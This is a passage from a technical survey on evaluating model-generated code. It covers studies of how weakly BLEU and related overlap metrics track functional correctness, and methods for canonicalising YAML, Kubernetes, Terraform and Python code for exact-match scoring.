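Human graders can misread code, so later studies ran it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. They calculated a BLEU score for every sample from a 12-billion-parameter Codex model and separated the samples that passed the tests from those that failed. In the four randomly chosen tasks they plotted, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

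The paper reports no correlation and shows only four plots. But it compares answers to the same task, which is a demanding test because differences in difficulty between tasks cannot raise the metric's apparent accuracy. This is also the comparison that matters to someone choosing among several answers from one model. The labels for wrong answers are reliable because a program that fails a test the reference passes must behave differently from the reference.

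In *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023) tried to raise ChatGPT's scores on a benchmark by rewording the request. Three of the researchers then voted on whether each of 100 randomly chosen outputs per task did the same thing as its reference. Translating C# to Java produced nearly twice as many equivalent outputs as writing Java methods from a description (59 of 100 against 31), but its BLEU score was lower (16.82 against 26.86).

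This comparison shows that a BLEU score can't be read as a rough success rate, but because it compares two tasks, it does not test whether BLEU can rank models on either one. Equivalence to the reference may also be too strict a test for the first task, because many descriptions were vague. One asked for the namespace used to encode messages, and the reference just returned a variable called `namespaceURI`.

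*MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) measured how well BLEU correlated with functional correctness on HumanEval tasks in four languages. The correlation was 0.29 for Java, 0.27 for Python, 0.24 for JavaScript and 0.13 for C++. chrF correlated more strongly in every language, with values between 0.35 and 0.39. The outputs came from a Codex model, so these results describe a much older generation of models than the paper's date suggests.

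The other 2025 study, *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, tested CrystalBLEU, which leaves out common word sequences, and CodeBLEU, which adds structural matching, but did not test plain BLEU. Its researchers compared the scores of equivalent pairs, each a slow and a fast Python program that solve the same problem, with the scores of non-equivalent pairs, which were either solutions to different problems or a program and a copy with one small, damaging change. In one example, replacing `!=` with `==` makes a palindrome checker give the wrong answer on every input tested.

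| Pair of programs | CrystalBLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to different problems | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Slow and fast solutions to the same problem | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| A program and a damaged copy | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Both scores are low for code unrelated to the task, but they are far higher for an almost correct program than for a correct one written differently from the reference. The damaged copies are artificial, and a model's wrong program will usually differ from the reference in more than one place. Still, as models improve, more of their wrong answers are likely to be almost correct, so correlations measured on older models may overstate how well these metrics work for current ones.

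### A 2026 study with random programs and checksums

Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, avoided both human graders and handwritten tests. They studied decompilation, the translation of machine-level code back into a higher-level language, and measured it with a round trip:

1. Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, generates a random C program that computes a checksum from its intermediate values.
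2. A compiler turns the program into machine code, once without optimisation (a setting called -O0) and once with heavy optimisation (-O3).
3. The model under test translates the machine code into LLVM code, a higher-level form that compilers use internally.
4. A compiler turns the LLVM code back into machine code.

BLEU then compares the original assembly code, the readable form of machine code, with the assembly code produced by the round trip. To test behaviour, the researchers run the final program and check whether its checksum matches the original. The checksum covers values from throughout the run, so it catches many errors that testing only the final output could miss.

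Of 1,024 programs generated for the test, LLM Compiler, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, translated 338 (33%) correctly at optimization level -O0 and 643 (63%) at -O3. Two conventional decompilers, RetDec and McToll, produced no correct program at either level.

The paper's breakdown of LLM Compiler's failures seems to swap the values in two rows between optimisation levels, since the totals reach 1,024 only if those values are switched back. With that correction, 458 translations at -O0 failed to compile, 26 crashed or ran forever, and 202 gave a wrong checksum. At -O3, the numbers were 105, 12 and 264.

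The researchers could score only the translations that compiled, 566 at -O0 and 919 at -O3. BLEU-1 in the table below counts only single tokens, and BLEU-4 is the usual version.

| Level | Score | Average if correct | Average if wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -O0 | BLEU-1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| -O0 | BLEU-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| -O0 | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| -O3 | BLEU-1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
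| -O3 | BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| -O3 | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

At -O0, correct and wrong translations had the same average BLEU-4 score, and wrong translations scored slightly higher on BLEU-1. At -O3, BLEU-4 had a weak but statistically significant relationship with correctness. The score distributions for correct and wrong translations overlapped almost completely. Programs with scores above 0.9 frequently failed the checksum test, and programs with scores below 0.7 often passed.

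BLEU also ranks the two optimisation levels in the wrong order. It is much higher at -O0, even though the model did worse there, both among all programs and among those that compiled (60% correct, against 70% at -O3). Unoptimised machine code probably repeats the same few patterns, which would raise the overlap whatever the program does.

Näumann and colleagues tested one model in a single run on random programs, which differ from the code people write. Excluding translations that failed to compile may also have lowered the correlations, if those translations looked least like the originals. The result is still hard to dismiss because the sample is large and the correctness test does not depend on human judgment.

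### Why high and low correlations can both be right

| Study | What the researchers compared | Who or what judged | BLEU's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeBLEU* | 3 or 4 whole systems | Ten judges | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Tran and colleagues | Single outputs | One developer | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Ghoummaid and colleagues | Single outputs | Functional correctness | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Näumann and colleagues | Single outputs | Checksums | −0.13 to 0.18 |

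Whether humans or tests judge the code matters because human graders reward something other than correctness. On the scale that Tran and colleagues used, a 3 meant that the code needed minor changes that the developer was willing to make. A manifest with one wrong port number might earn a 3 from a human but would fail a test. Near misses also get high BLEU scores, so BLEU agrees better with people than with tests. The developer in that study could also see the reference, which may have favoured outputs that resembled it.

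Averaging accounts for much of the remaining difference. When one of two variables is a yes-or-no result, such as passing a test, the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of correct and wrong outputs, s is the standard deviation of all scores, and p is the share of correct outputs. For BLEU-4 at -O3, the averages differ by 3 points out of 100, p is 0.70 and r is 0.18. The standard deviation must then be roughly 7.6 points, so the variation between individual outputs swamps the 3 points that correctness is worth.

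Suppose two models whose scores follow this pattern each answer 500 tasks, and one gets 50% right and the other 70%. Their expected average BLEU scores are 58.5 and 59.1. The difference is tiny, but averaging 500 scores also reduces chance variation, so the better model would have the higher average about nine times in ten. With 5,000 tasks, it almost always would. A metric with a per-sample correlation of 0.18 could therefore have a system-level correlation close to 1.

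This works only if the errors are random and affect both models alike. Suppose the better model habitually writes in a style that differs from the references, and this lowers its score by one point per answer. Its expected average then drops to 58.1, below the other model's, and adding tasks makes the wrong ranking more likely.

Differences in style can easily lower a text-overlap score by more than one point. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a "concise" Java method rather than just a Java method, BLEU rose from 21.59 to 26.86. In a pilot with 100 tasks, it rose from 10.42 to 13.11 when they told the model to remove comments and use the benchmark's naming scheme, among other clean-up instructions. It then rose to 22.14 when they named the methods that the reference solution calls, which gave away part of the answer. They did not check how many more outputs became correct at each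 step, but it seems unlikely that the word "concise" did much for correctness.

The same effect may appear between kinds of model in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared eleven techniques. Large language models and techniques built on them generally translated more methods correctly than older neural systems did, but their lead was smaller when measured by CodeBLEU. One plausible reason is that the newer models write correct code that differs from the reference translation. The study also examined 570 failed translations of single methods. About half contained errors that a compiler can detect from types and declarations, most commonly a wrong function signature. Such an error may involve only one or two tokens.

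Large differences between models make ranking easier still. In the *CodeBLEU* paper's comparison of code translation, BLEU scores ranged from 44.5 for an old statistical method to 81.1 for human programmers. Almost any sensible metric would rank those two correctly. The best neural system scored 80.2, less than a point below the programmers, and people want a metric mainly for choosing between systems that close.

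### When BLEU is informative

BLEU works best when a task has essentially one good answer, because correct outputs then look similar. This is nearly true of small bug fixes and of completing a line whose names the surrounding code already determines. But text exact match also works well on such tasks, and it had a higher correlation than BLEU for bug fixes in the *CodeBLEU* paper.

On open-ended tasks, BLEU can still separate models if the gap is large and the models write in a similar style. It is reasonable to be cautious about gaps smaller than the ten points needed on CoNaLa, though that threshold may not apply everywhere. Comparing successive versions of one model is safer than comparing models from different developers, if the prompt stays the same. BLEU can also identify answers unrelated to the task. None of the studies supports using it to decide whether a particular program is correct.

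The references must also be new to the model. Evtikhiev and Sokolov left Codex out of their Hearthstone comparison because it reproduced the reference solutions, apparently from memory, which earns a perfect BLEU score. Tests would not detect memorisation either, but a text-overlap score rewards memorised wording even when the code around it is wrong.

### The case for keeping it as a cheap signal

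Few researchers now defend BLEU as a measure of correctness. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), BLEU and pass@k are two common metrics for generation tasks, but BLEU measures overlapping word sequences, which do not capture functional correctness. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes the tests.

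Text-overlap scores are now mostly used as a supplement. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@k as its main result and adds ROUGE-L and CodeBLEU to measure closeness to the reference. Some studies still rely more heavily on overlap scores. For example, *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) uses CrystalBLEU and CodeBLEU to score code translation and code generation.

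Evtikhiev and Sokolov give two arguments for keeping text-overlap metrics, besides the familiar one that tests take work to write. First, weak models may fail nearly every test, so pass rates cannot distinguish them. Second, some failed answers are more useful than others. In their example, the task is to remove the empty entries from a Python dictionary. One answer builds a filtered dictionary but has an extra bracket, and another only lists the dictionary's values. Both fail, but a developer could fix the first in seconds.

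The argument about useful failures is valid but limited. BLEU may give the first answer a higher score for being closer, but the score cannot distinguish a repairable answer from a correct one, and a user who trusts it might never look for the extra bracket. A developer who wants to know how much editing an answer needs would do better with edit distance, which measures something close to that.

A graded score is useful during training while a model is still weak. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which trains models to write code in several programming languages, notes that pass rates are hard to interpret early on and uses CodeBLEU as a smoother indicator of whether training is stable. It never uses CodeBLEU to choose between models. This seems the right way to use the score, since a sudden fall in overlap is a useful warning even if a small rise means nothing.

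The most common argument for using BLEU is that tests take effort to write, and the correlations allow a rough estimate of how much effort BLEU saves. If the errors are random and the models do not differ in style, BLEU scores on N tasks are about as informative for comparing two models as test results on r² × N tasks. Scoring 500 tasks with BLEU is then about as informative as testing 16 tasks if r is 0.18, or 42 if r is 0.29, the highest of the four correlations that Ghoummaid and colleagues found for BLEU. An evaluator who can write tests for a few dozen tasks may therefore learn as much from them as from BLEU on the whole benchmark, and the test results will not depend on how closely a model's style matches the references.

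At r = 0.18, one test result is about as informative as 31 BLEU scores, but for the Kubernetes problems described earlier, running the tests took over 1,600 times as long as comparing the text. BLEU could therefore save machine time there if its correlation with the tests were similar and plenty of tasks with references were available. To check whether BLEU tracks correctness on that task, the evaluator would first have to run both BLEU and the tests on a sample of the same outputs, then repeat this for each new model whose style might differ.

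## Parsing and canonicalising configuration files

Comparing the structure of configuration files takes hardly more time than comparing their text, but choosing which differences to ignore is hard. Xu and colleagues needed only a short time to compare a model's answers with the references using BLEU, edit distance and two comparisons of the parsed YAML.

### From a model's reply to a score

In outline, the procedure looks like this:

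```text
score(reply, reference, rules):
    text = extract_file(reply)
    try:       candidate = parse_all(text)
    on error:  record "parse failure" and return 0
    if any document in candidate is not a mapping:
        record "not a configuration" and return 0
    expected = parse_all(reference)
    return 1 if canonical(candidate, rules) equals
                canonical(expected, rules), otherwise 0

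canonical(node, rules):
    mapping:  add defaults, canonicalise each value, sort the keys
    list:     canonicalise each item; sort only if the rules allow it here
    scalar:   write the value in the standard form for its type
```

The canonicalisation rules depend on where a node is in the file, because sorting a list may be safe under one key but not under another.

Extraction comes first because models often surround a file with explanation or Markdown code fences. *Doc2CI* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied files that configure automatic build and test services, and stripped Markdown fences from the replies even though the prompt asked for YAML alone. Xu and colleagues use more elaborate rules, one of which deletes everything before the line containing `apiVersion:`. Candidate A, the correct manifest with reordered keys, begins with `kind: Service`. Applied literally, the rule would delete that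 line and corrupt a correct answer before any comparison. It is safer to take the contents of the code fence, or the whole reply if there is no fence, and to decide beforehand how to handle several fenced blocks.

Parsing alone is not a sufficient check, because a sentence such as "I cannot help with that" is a valid YAML file containing one string. Ghaleb therefore counts an output as parsed only if it loads as a mapping. An output that fails should score 0 and stay in the average, since dropping it would reward a model for writing malformed files on tasks that are hard for it. Counting parse failures separately shows how much of a low score comes from syntax. Charts for Helm, a packaging tool for Kubernetes, contain template placeholders, so an evaluator would have to render the templates before parsing them. Davineni's editing tool skips charts that do not parse.

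The loader should also be safe. Some YAML loaders can build arbitrary program objects from type tags in the file, which is risky when a model wrote the file.

After canonicalisation, an evaluator can compare two structures recursively, walking through both together and reporting where they first differ, for example at `spec.ports[0].targetPort`. The evaluator can also write each structure out as text in a fixed format and compare the strings or their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. Hashes are convenient when a model produces many answers to one task, because the evaluator can group identical answers in a single pass.

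A recursive comparison needs to check types as well as values. Python treats `True` and `1` as equal, so a plain comparison of two Python dictionaries would count `replicas: true` as a match for `replicas: 1`. Kubernetes requires a whole number there and would reject `true`. YAML's definition of equality requires the types to match.

Ghaleb's version of exact match looks different, since it requires two canonicalised files to have a Levenshtein similarity of 1. The Levenshtein distance d is edit distance counted in characters, here between two strings x and y. A common way to scale it is

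$$s(x,y) = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

where the bars denote length. The similarity is 1 only if d is 0, and d is 0 only if x and y are the same string. The test is therefore identical to comparing the canonical texts directly. It is also identical to comparing the structures, as long as the program that writes the text gives equal structures the same text and different structures different texts.

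Rounding can make a similarity score equal 1 even when two configurations differ. Written as compact JSON, the reference Service manifest has 136 characters, so the wrong digit in Candidate B gives a similarity of 1 − 1/136, or 0.993. In a file of more than 200 characters, the same mistake would give a similarity that rounds to 1.00 at two decimal places.

### Differences that disappear on loading

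A YAML loader discards much of what makes two equivalent files look different, though each discarded detail occasionally matters.

**Key order** makes no difference when an evaluator compares Python dictionaries, and the YAML Language Development Team says to use a list of one-key mappings when order matters. But Python's JSON writer keeps keys in insertion order unless the programmer turns on sorting. Without sorting, Candidate A would get a different hash from the reference, which is a false negative.

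**Comments** are lost too, which is usually harmless. An exception is cloud-init, a program that sets up new cloud servers and recognises its configuration by the first line, `#cloud-config`, which YAML treats as a comment. A candidate without that line would pass the comparison, but cloud-init would ignore the file. Comments can also matter to the evaluator. Xu and colleagues keep some of their grading instructions, such as a list of acceptable versions, in comments in the reference files, so their software has to read them before an ordinary loader discards them.

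**Quoting and block style** rarely change a piece of text. `name: web`, `name: "web"` and `{name: web}` all load as the same mapping. Longer strings need more care, because `|` keeps line breaks, `>` turns most of them into spaces, and `|-` drops the final one. Consider two ways to write a command in a build file:

```yaml
run: make test
```

```yaml
run: |
  make test
```

The second string ends with a line break. A shell runs both commands identically, but the comparison gives 0. Trimming the ends of strings would fix this for commands, but it could hide a real difference in a field that holds the contents of a file.

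**Anchors** let a file define a node once and refer to it again by an alias. The loader replaces each alias with the node and forgets the anchor's name, so a file with aliases equals one that spells everything out. *Merge keys* go a step further and copy the entries of one mapping into another:

```yaml
ports:
  - &first
    name: http
    protocol: TCP
    port: 80
  - <<: *first
    name: metrics
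    port: 9090
```

Under YAML 1.1, the second port inherits `protocol: TCP` from the first and overrides the other two values. YAML 1.2 dropped merge keys, so a strict 1.2 loader leaves an ordinary key called `<<` in the data. If the target tool still accepts merge keys, as GitLab's build service does, a comparison using the strict loader rejects a correct candidate that writes out the protocol in full.

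Duplicate keys are an error in YAML, but not every loader reports them. PyYAML, a widely used Python library, silently keeps the last value. A candidate with `targetPort: 8081` followed by `targetPort: 8080` would therefore match a reference with `targetPort: 8080`, although the candidate file is invalid. The evaluator has to configure the loader to reject duplicates or add a check.

Several documents can share one file, separated by three dashes. One Kubernetes example puts a Pod in the first document and a Service in the second. An evaluator who loads only the first would miss any error in the Service, and one who compares the documents as an ordered list would reject a candidate that puts the Service first. Davineni's tool looks up documents by kind and name, which solves both problems in most cases. File order can still matter when one object depends on another. If a file lists a namespace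 after the objects that belong in it, kubectl submits those objects too early and they fail.

### Types, and why `on` can become `true`

Quotes matter when the text looks like a number or a boolean. A loader assigns a type to an unquoted scalar by matching it against patterns. `80` matches the pattern for whole numbers, while the quotes make `"80"` a string. *Introduction to YAML Schemas and Tags* (2018) gives the same contrast for `true` and `"true"`.

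Whether to treat `80` and `"80"` as equal depends on the tool that will use the file. In a Kubernetes manifest, the value of an environment variable must be a string, so `value: "80"` works and `value: 80` is an error. For this reason, Davineni's tool keeps the quotes when it changes a quoted number. Terraform, which creates cloud resources from configuration files, converts between numbers and strings where needed, so treating the two as equal does little harm there.

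The patterns also changed between versions of YAML. Ben-Kiki, Evans and Ingerson (2005), in *Boolean Language-Independent Type for YAML™ Version 1.1*, wanted booleans to be readable as English words, so their pattern accepts 22 spellings, including `yes`, `no`, `on`, `off` and the single letters `y` and `n`. Any unquoted scalar that matches becomes a boolean, even if its author meant it as text. A pull request to PyYAML mentions the best-known example, Norway's country code `NO`, which becomes false.

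Keys are scalars too, so the pattern also applies to them. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build and test service, uses the top-level key `on` for the events that start a workflow. A YAML 1.1 loader turns this key into the boolean true. According to the list of changes in YAML (2021), version 1.2 recognises only `true` and `false`, with their capitalised forms, as booleans, so `on` remains a string. Version 1.2 dates from 2009, but PyYAML still applies the 1.1 rules by default, according to ryl's *YAML version compatibility*.

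Misreading `on` as a boolean often doesn't affect the score, because the loader does it in both the reference and the candidate. It causes a false negative if the candidate quotes the key as `"on"`, which GitHub treats as the same key, and a false positive if the candidate has `yes` instead of `on`. It can also stop the evaluation, because Python raises an error when sorting a boolean with string keys. Ghaleb chose a YAML 1.2 loader so that `on` would stay a string.

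Parsing every file as YAML 1.2 does not solve the problem, because some tools follow the 1.1 rules. A number with a leading zero is octal in YAML 1.1 and decimal in 1.2. In Kubernetes, `defaultMode: 0644` means 420 in decimal, but a 1.2 loader reads it as 644. A comparison using that loader would reject a candidate with the equivalent value 420 and accept one with 644, which is outside the range Kubernetes allows. YAML 1.1 also reads some numbers in base 60, so an unquoted `22:22`, perhaps meant as a pair of ports, becomes 22 × 60 + 22, or 1,342.

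An evaluator should therefore load each file using the rules of the tool it is written for. Even that may be only approximate. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* documentation states that its YAML parser does not fully implement the specification. According to ryl, most files contain nothing whose meaning differs between the two YAML versions, so the problem mainly affects a few formats such as GitHub's.

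### Defaults and units

Many fields have default values, and a file that includes a default value means the same as one that omits it. For a Service, Kubernetes sets `protocol` to TCP, `type` to ClusterIP and `targetPort` to the same number as `port`. The canonicaliser can add missing defaults to both files before comparing them. A fixed list of values is not enough for this, because the default for `targetPort` depends on `port`.

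Another option is to have Kubernetes fill in the defaults through a server-side dry run, in which kubectl submits the manifest and gets back the completed object without creating anything. This needs a running Kubernetes server of the right version. Before comparing results, the evaluator must also remove values that the server generates, such as an identifier and a creation time.

Adding defaults can produce false positives when a file updates something that already exists. A Kubernetes Deployment, which keeps a number of identical Pods running, defaults to one replica. But people who use an autoscaler leave out `replicas` so that the autoscaler controls the number. If the evaluator fills in the default, their manifest becomes identical to one with `replicas: 1`. If the autoscaler has raised the number to ten, applying the manifest with `replicas: 1` would cut it to one, at least until the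 autoscaler reacted.

Units need similar treatment. In Kubernetes, `1000m` of processor time equals `1`, since `m` stands for thousandths. Kubernetes' *quantity resource* documentation describes a canonical form with no fractional digits and the largest suffix that loses no precision, which turns `1024Mi` of memory into `1Gi`. Comparing canonical forms as strings can still miss equal values, because the canonical form keeps the family of suffixes the author used. For example, `1Gi` and `1073741824` are the same number of bytes but have different canonical forms. Converting both to a plain number avoids this.

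The conversion should also round up anything finer than a thousandth, as Kubernetes does, so that `0.1m` equals `1m`. It must apply only to fields that hold quantities, because the labels `1000m` and `1` are different. Some tools also have aliases for names. Ansible, for instance, accepts a short and a full name for the same module.

### Which lists are safe to sort

Sorting every list would be the easiest way to ignore list order, and it would be a serious mistake. Take the command that a container runs:

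```yaml
command: ["cp", "/config/new", "/config/current"]
```

Swapping the two paths copies the old file over the new one, but sorting makes the two commands identical. Build workflows have the same problem on a larger scale. Their steps run in order, so after sorting, a workflow that publishes a program before testing it would match one that tests first.

Other lists behave like sets. In GitHub Actions, `on: [push, pull_request]` starts a workflow on either event, and swapping the two has no effect. YAML treats all lists as ordered, so the rules for which lists can be reordered have to come from the tool that reads the file.

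Kubernetes records part of it in its schema, the formal description of its objects. The Server-Side Apply documentation describes three types of list:

| List type | How Kubernetes treats the list | What a canonicaliser can do |
|---|---|---|
| `atomic` | Replaces it as a whole | Keep the order |
| `set` | Merges unique scalar items | Sort the items |
| `map` | Merges items identified by named fields | Sort the items by those fields |

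Kubernetes' *KEP-555*, the proposal behind these types, describes the third, `map`, as a list used as a dictionary, most often with `name` as the key. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* shows the schema entry for a Pod's containers, which has type `map` and key `name`. The ports of a Service have a two-part key, made up of the port number and the protocol. Authors may leave out the protocol, so the canonicaliser must add defaults before it sorts the list.

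These types were designed for merging changes that several people make to one object, so they are good evidence of whether order matters, but not proof. Kubernetes also gives the type `map` to a Pod's init containers, the setup programs that it runs one at a time, in list order, before the main ones. If one downloads a file and the next unpacks it, a canonicaliser that relied on the schema would accept the reverse order. The evaluator has to add such exceptions by hand.

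Such types may not be available elsewhere. Kubernetes treats every list in a custom resource, an object type that users define, as atomic unless the type's author specifies otherwise. JSON Schema, the format of the schemas that Ghaleb used for four build services, can require a list's items to be unique but cannot declare their order irrelevant. When nobody knows whether order matters, it is better to keep it. This may produce false negatives, but the evaluator can find them by reading the failures.

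### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

Once the rules have been applied, the canonical structure still has to be written out as text if the evaluator wants to hash it. JSON is the usual choice. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a standard way to do this, called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme:

1. Reject repeated keys, invalid Unicode and numbers that do not fit the usual 64-bit floating-point format.
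2. Write no spaces or line breaks between elements.
3. Write strings with fixed escape sequences, and numbers as JavaScript prints them, so `4.50` becomes `4.5` and `2e-3` becomes `0.002`.
4. Sort the keys of every object at every level, by the numeric codes of their characters.
5. Encode the result as UTF-8.

It was written for digital signatures, where sender and receiver must compute the same hash from the same data. A signature scheme has to be conservative, because treating two different messages as identical would let an attacker swap them.

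The scheme preserves list order, treats 80 and `"80"` as different values, and does not recognise equivalent units. It also distinguishes between é written as a single Unicode character and é written as an e followed by an accent. JSON has no concept of defaults, which Rundgren and colleagues count as an advantage over XML, so the scheme has no rule for them. Any normalisation that depends on knowledge of Kubernetes or GitHub has to happen before this step.

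The scheme can merge different values only when they are numbers. A 64-bit floating-point number cannot represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,992, so a JSON parser that uses this format reads 9,007,199,254,740,993 as 9,007,199,254,740,992. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing longer numbers as strings. Converting YAML to JSON can also merge different keys. YAML allows numbers as keys but JSON allows only strings, so many converters write both `80` and `"80"` as `"80"`.

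An evaluator who hashes both files with the same program does not strictly need the standard, because any consistent way of writing them will do. The standard is useful when different programs have to produce the same hash. For example, even with sorted keys, Python's JSON writer prints `1.0` where the standard requires `1`.

### Renaming resources in infrastructure files

Infrastructure files contain names that matter only inside the file. In Terraform, `aws_subnet.public` is a resource of type `aws_subnet`, a section of a private network on Amazon's cloud. Other resources use the label `public` to refer to it. Renaming the label everywhere doesn't change the network, much as renaming a local variable doesn't change what a program does.

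Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, remove these differences before scoring. They reduce each file to a list of resources, their settings and the dependencies between resources. They then group the resources by type, sort each group by its original labels, and rename the members `aws_subnet_0`, `aws_subnet_1` and so on. They update the dependencies and settings to use the new labels.

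The sorting is the weak point because the original labels are arbitrary. Suppose the reference has a public and a private subnet, with a server in the public one, and a candidate defines the same network but names the subnets `front` and `rear`.

| Subnet | Label in reference | Becomes | Label in candidate | Becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | `public` | `aws_subnet_1` | `front` | `aws_subnet_0` |
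| Private | `private` | `aws_subnet_0` | `rear` | `aws_subnet_1` |

The server now depends on `aws_subnet_1` in the reference and on `aws_subnet_0` in the candidate. The two networks are identical, but comparing the renamed files directly gives a score of 0.

Sorting by arbitrary labels can misalign graphs that are identical apart from those labels, so the comparison can miss a true match but never report a false one. If two files are identical after renaming, applying the first file's renaming and then reversing the second's is a consistent renaming that turns the first original into the second, so the originals differ only in their labels.

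Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because they never compare the renamed files directly. Their two scores match resources by type, so the labels don't affect the result, and the renaming mainly makes the output easier to read. However, matching by type can miss errors. Suppose a candidate has both subnets but wrongly puts the server in the private one. It still has one server attached to one of two subnets, and the settings of each type are unchanged, so both scores would be perfect.

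An exact test must pair resources so that both their settings and their dependencies agree. For small files, a program can try every pairing within each type. Three subnets and two servers allow 3! × 2! = 12 pairings. Ten resources of one type allow more than 3.6 million, so it makes sense to pair resources by their settings first and try alternatives only where several have identical settings.

### Results for the running example

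Without any rules specific to Kubernetes, the reference manifest has this canonical form, with line breaks added here for legibility:

```json
{"apiVersion":"v1","kind":"Service","metadata":{"name":"web"},
"spec":{"ports":[{"port":80,"targetPort":8080}],
"selector":{"app":"web"}}}
```

Candidate A, with its keys in another order, produces exactly the same text and scores 1. Candidate B has 8081 in place of 8080 and scores 0. Candidate C parses without an error, but its `spec` is different:

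```json
"spec":{"app":"web","ports":[{"port":80,"targetPort":8080}],
"selector":null}
```

It also scores 0, although BLEU gave it full marks. All three verdicts agree with what happens on the cluster.

It is easy to find a correct file that fails. Candidate D is the reference with the protocol written out:

```yaml
  ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 80
      targetPort: 8080
```

If a generated Kubernetes Service includes `protocol: TCP` and the reference omits it, the extra key makes the score 0, even though the Services are the same because Kubernetes defaults to TCP. This false negative is likely to be common, since Kubernetes' own examples include the line. Filling in default values in both files before comparing them fixes it. An evaluator can find such gaps by listing where failed candidates differ from their references. If `protocol` appears repeatedly with the value TCP, the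 rule that fills in that default is missing.

False positives are harder to find because they are mixed in with the real successes. Candidate E is the reference with `targetPort: "8080"`, in quotes. Kubernetes treats a string in this field as the name of a port on the Pods, and it rejects the file because a port name must contain at least one letter. But if the evaluator applies the rule Yang and colleagues use for Terraform files, which treats 1, 1.0 and `"1"` as the same value, candidate E matches the reference.

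| Candidate | Works? | Parsed, keys sorted | Defaults added | Numbers and numeric strings merged as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keys reordered | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: wrong target port | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: indentation lost | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: explicit `protocol: TCP` | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E: quoted target port | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two more of their rules would fail in the same way. One ignores case, so it would treat the Kubernetes memory limits `400M` (400 million bytes) and `400m` (less than one byte) as equal. The other ignores names, because a user's choice of name in Terraform may reasonably differ from the reference. It would accept a Kubernetes Service called `db` where the reference has `web`, even though applications that look for `web` would not find it.

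## Canonical comparison of programs, function calls and regular expressions

Canonicalisation works on a Service manifest because the file is a finite piece of data and Kubernetes documents most of the permitted variations. Programmers can write the same computation in unlimited ways, so no set of rules will match all the equivalent programs. A function call, which a model uses to operate an outside tool, is much simpler than a program, and the main difficulty is deciding which argument values to accept. Two regular expressions, which are patterns for searching and checking text, always reduce to the same canonical form if they match exactly the same strings.

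### From Python source to a normalised tree

Python's standard library includes a parser, so a basic structural comparison takes very little code:

```python
import ast

def same_tree(a, b):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(a)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(b))
```

`ast.parse` builds the syntax tree, and `ast.dump` converts it to text. The parser discards comments, blank lines, redundant parentheses and the choice between single and double quotes. It keeps docstrings, the descriptions at the top of a function, because Python treats them as ordinary strings. *Deduplicating and Ranking Solution Programs for Suggesting Reference Solutions* (2023), which looks for repeated answers among submitted programs, removes docstrings by deleting string literals that the program never assigns to a variable.

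Names survive parsing. These two functions both return the positive numbers in a list, but their trees differ:

```python
def positives(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:            # keep values above zero
        if x > 0:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

```python
def positives(xs):
    kept = []
    for value in xs:
        if (value > 0):
            kept.append(value)
    return kept
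```

Once a canonicaliser has renamed the local variables by order of appearance, both functions become:

```python
def positives(xs):
    v0 = []
    for v1 in xs:
        if v1 > 0:
            v0.append(v1)
    return v0
```

Numbering by order of appearance is reliable here because a program's statements have a fixed order. Terraform resources can appear in any order, so renaming them this way could misalign two identical networks.

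Some names have to stay as they are. `append` is a method of Python's lists, and tests will call the function by the name `positives`. *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* (2024) renames variables in generated programs for visual tasks but skips `image_patch` and `answer`, presumably because the surrounding code relies on them. Parameters are a borderline case. Renaming `xs` doesn't affect the call `positives([3, -1])`, but it breaks `positives(xs=[3, -1])`.

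The new names also have to be consistent across the whole function. *TipsC* (2018), a system that suggests corrections to students' C programs, renames variables separately within each expression, which makes `a - b` and `b - a` look the same. This is acceptable for TipsC because it only needs to measure similarity, but an exact match would wrongly count the two expressions as equal.

Sorting the import statements is usually harmless. An exception is a file that imports two functions with the same name:

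```python
from math import sqrt
from cmath import sqrt
```

The second line replaces the first `sqrt`, so `sqrt(-1)` returns an imaginary number, but the same call raises an error if the lines are swapped. A safe canonicaliser keeps imports in their original order when two of them define the same name, or when `import *` hides which names they define.

### Rewrites that change behaviour

*SCOPE* (2025) translates steps of mathematical reasoning into code and normalises the code so that equivalent steps match. It renames variables, sorts the operands of commutative operations and evaluates constant expressions, so `x = 5 * 3` and `result = 3 * 5` become the same. These rules suit whole-number arithmetic, but several are unsafe in ordinary programs.

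Swapping operands can change the result if one has a side effect, meaning that evaluating it changes something else. Suppose `read()` returns the next digit of the input, and the input is 42. Then `read() * 10 + read()` gives 42, but `read() + read() * 10` gives 4 + 20, or 24. Order also matters in conditions such as `x != 0 and 10 / x > 1`, which is false when `x` is 0 but divides by zero if its halves are swapped. In Python, `+` is not always commutative, because it also joins strings.

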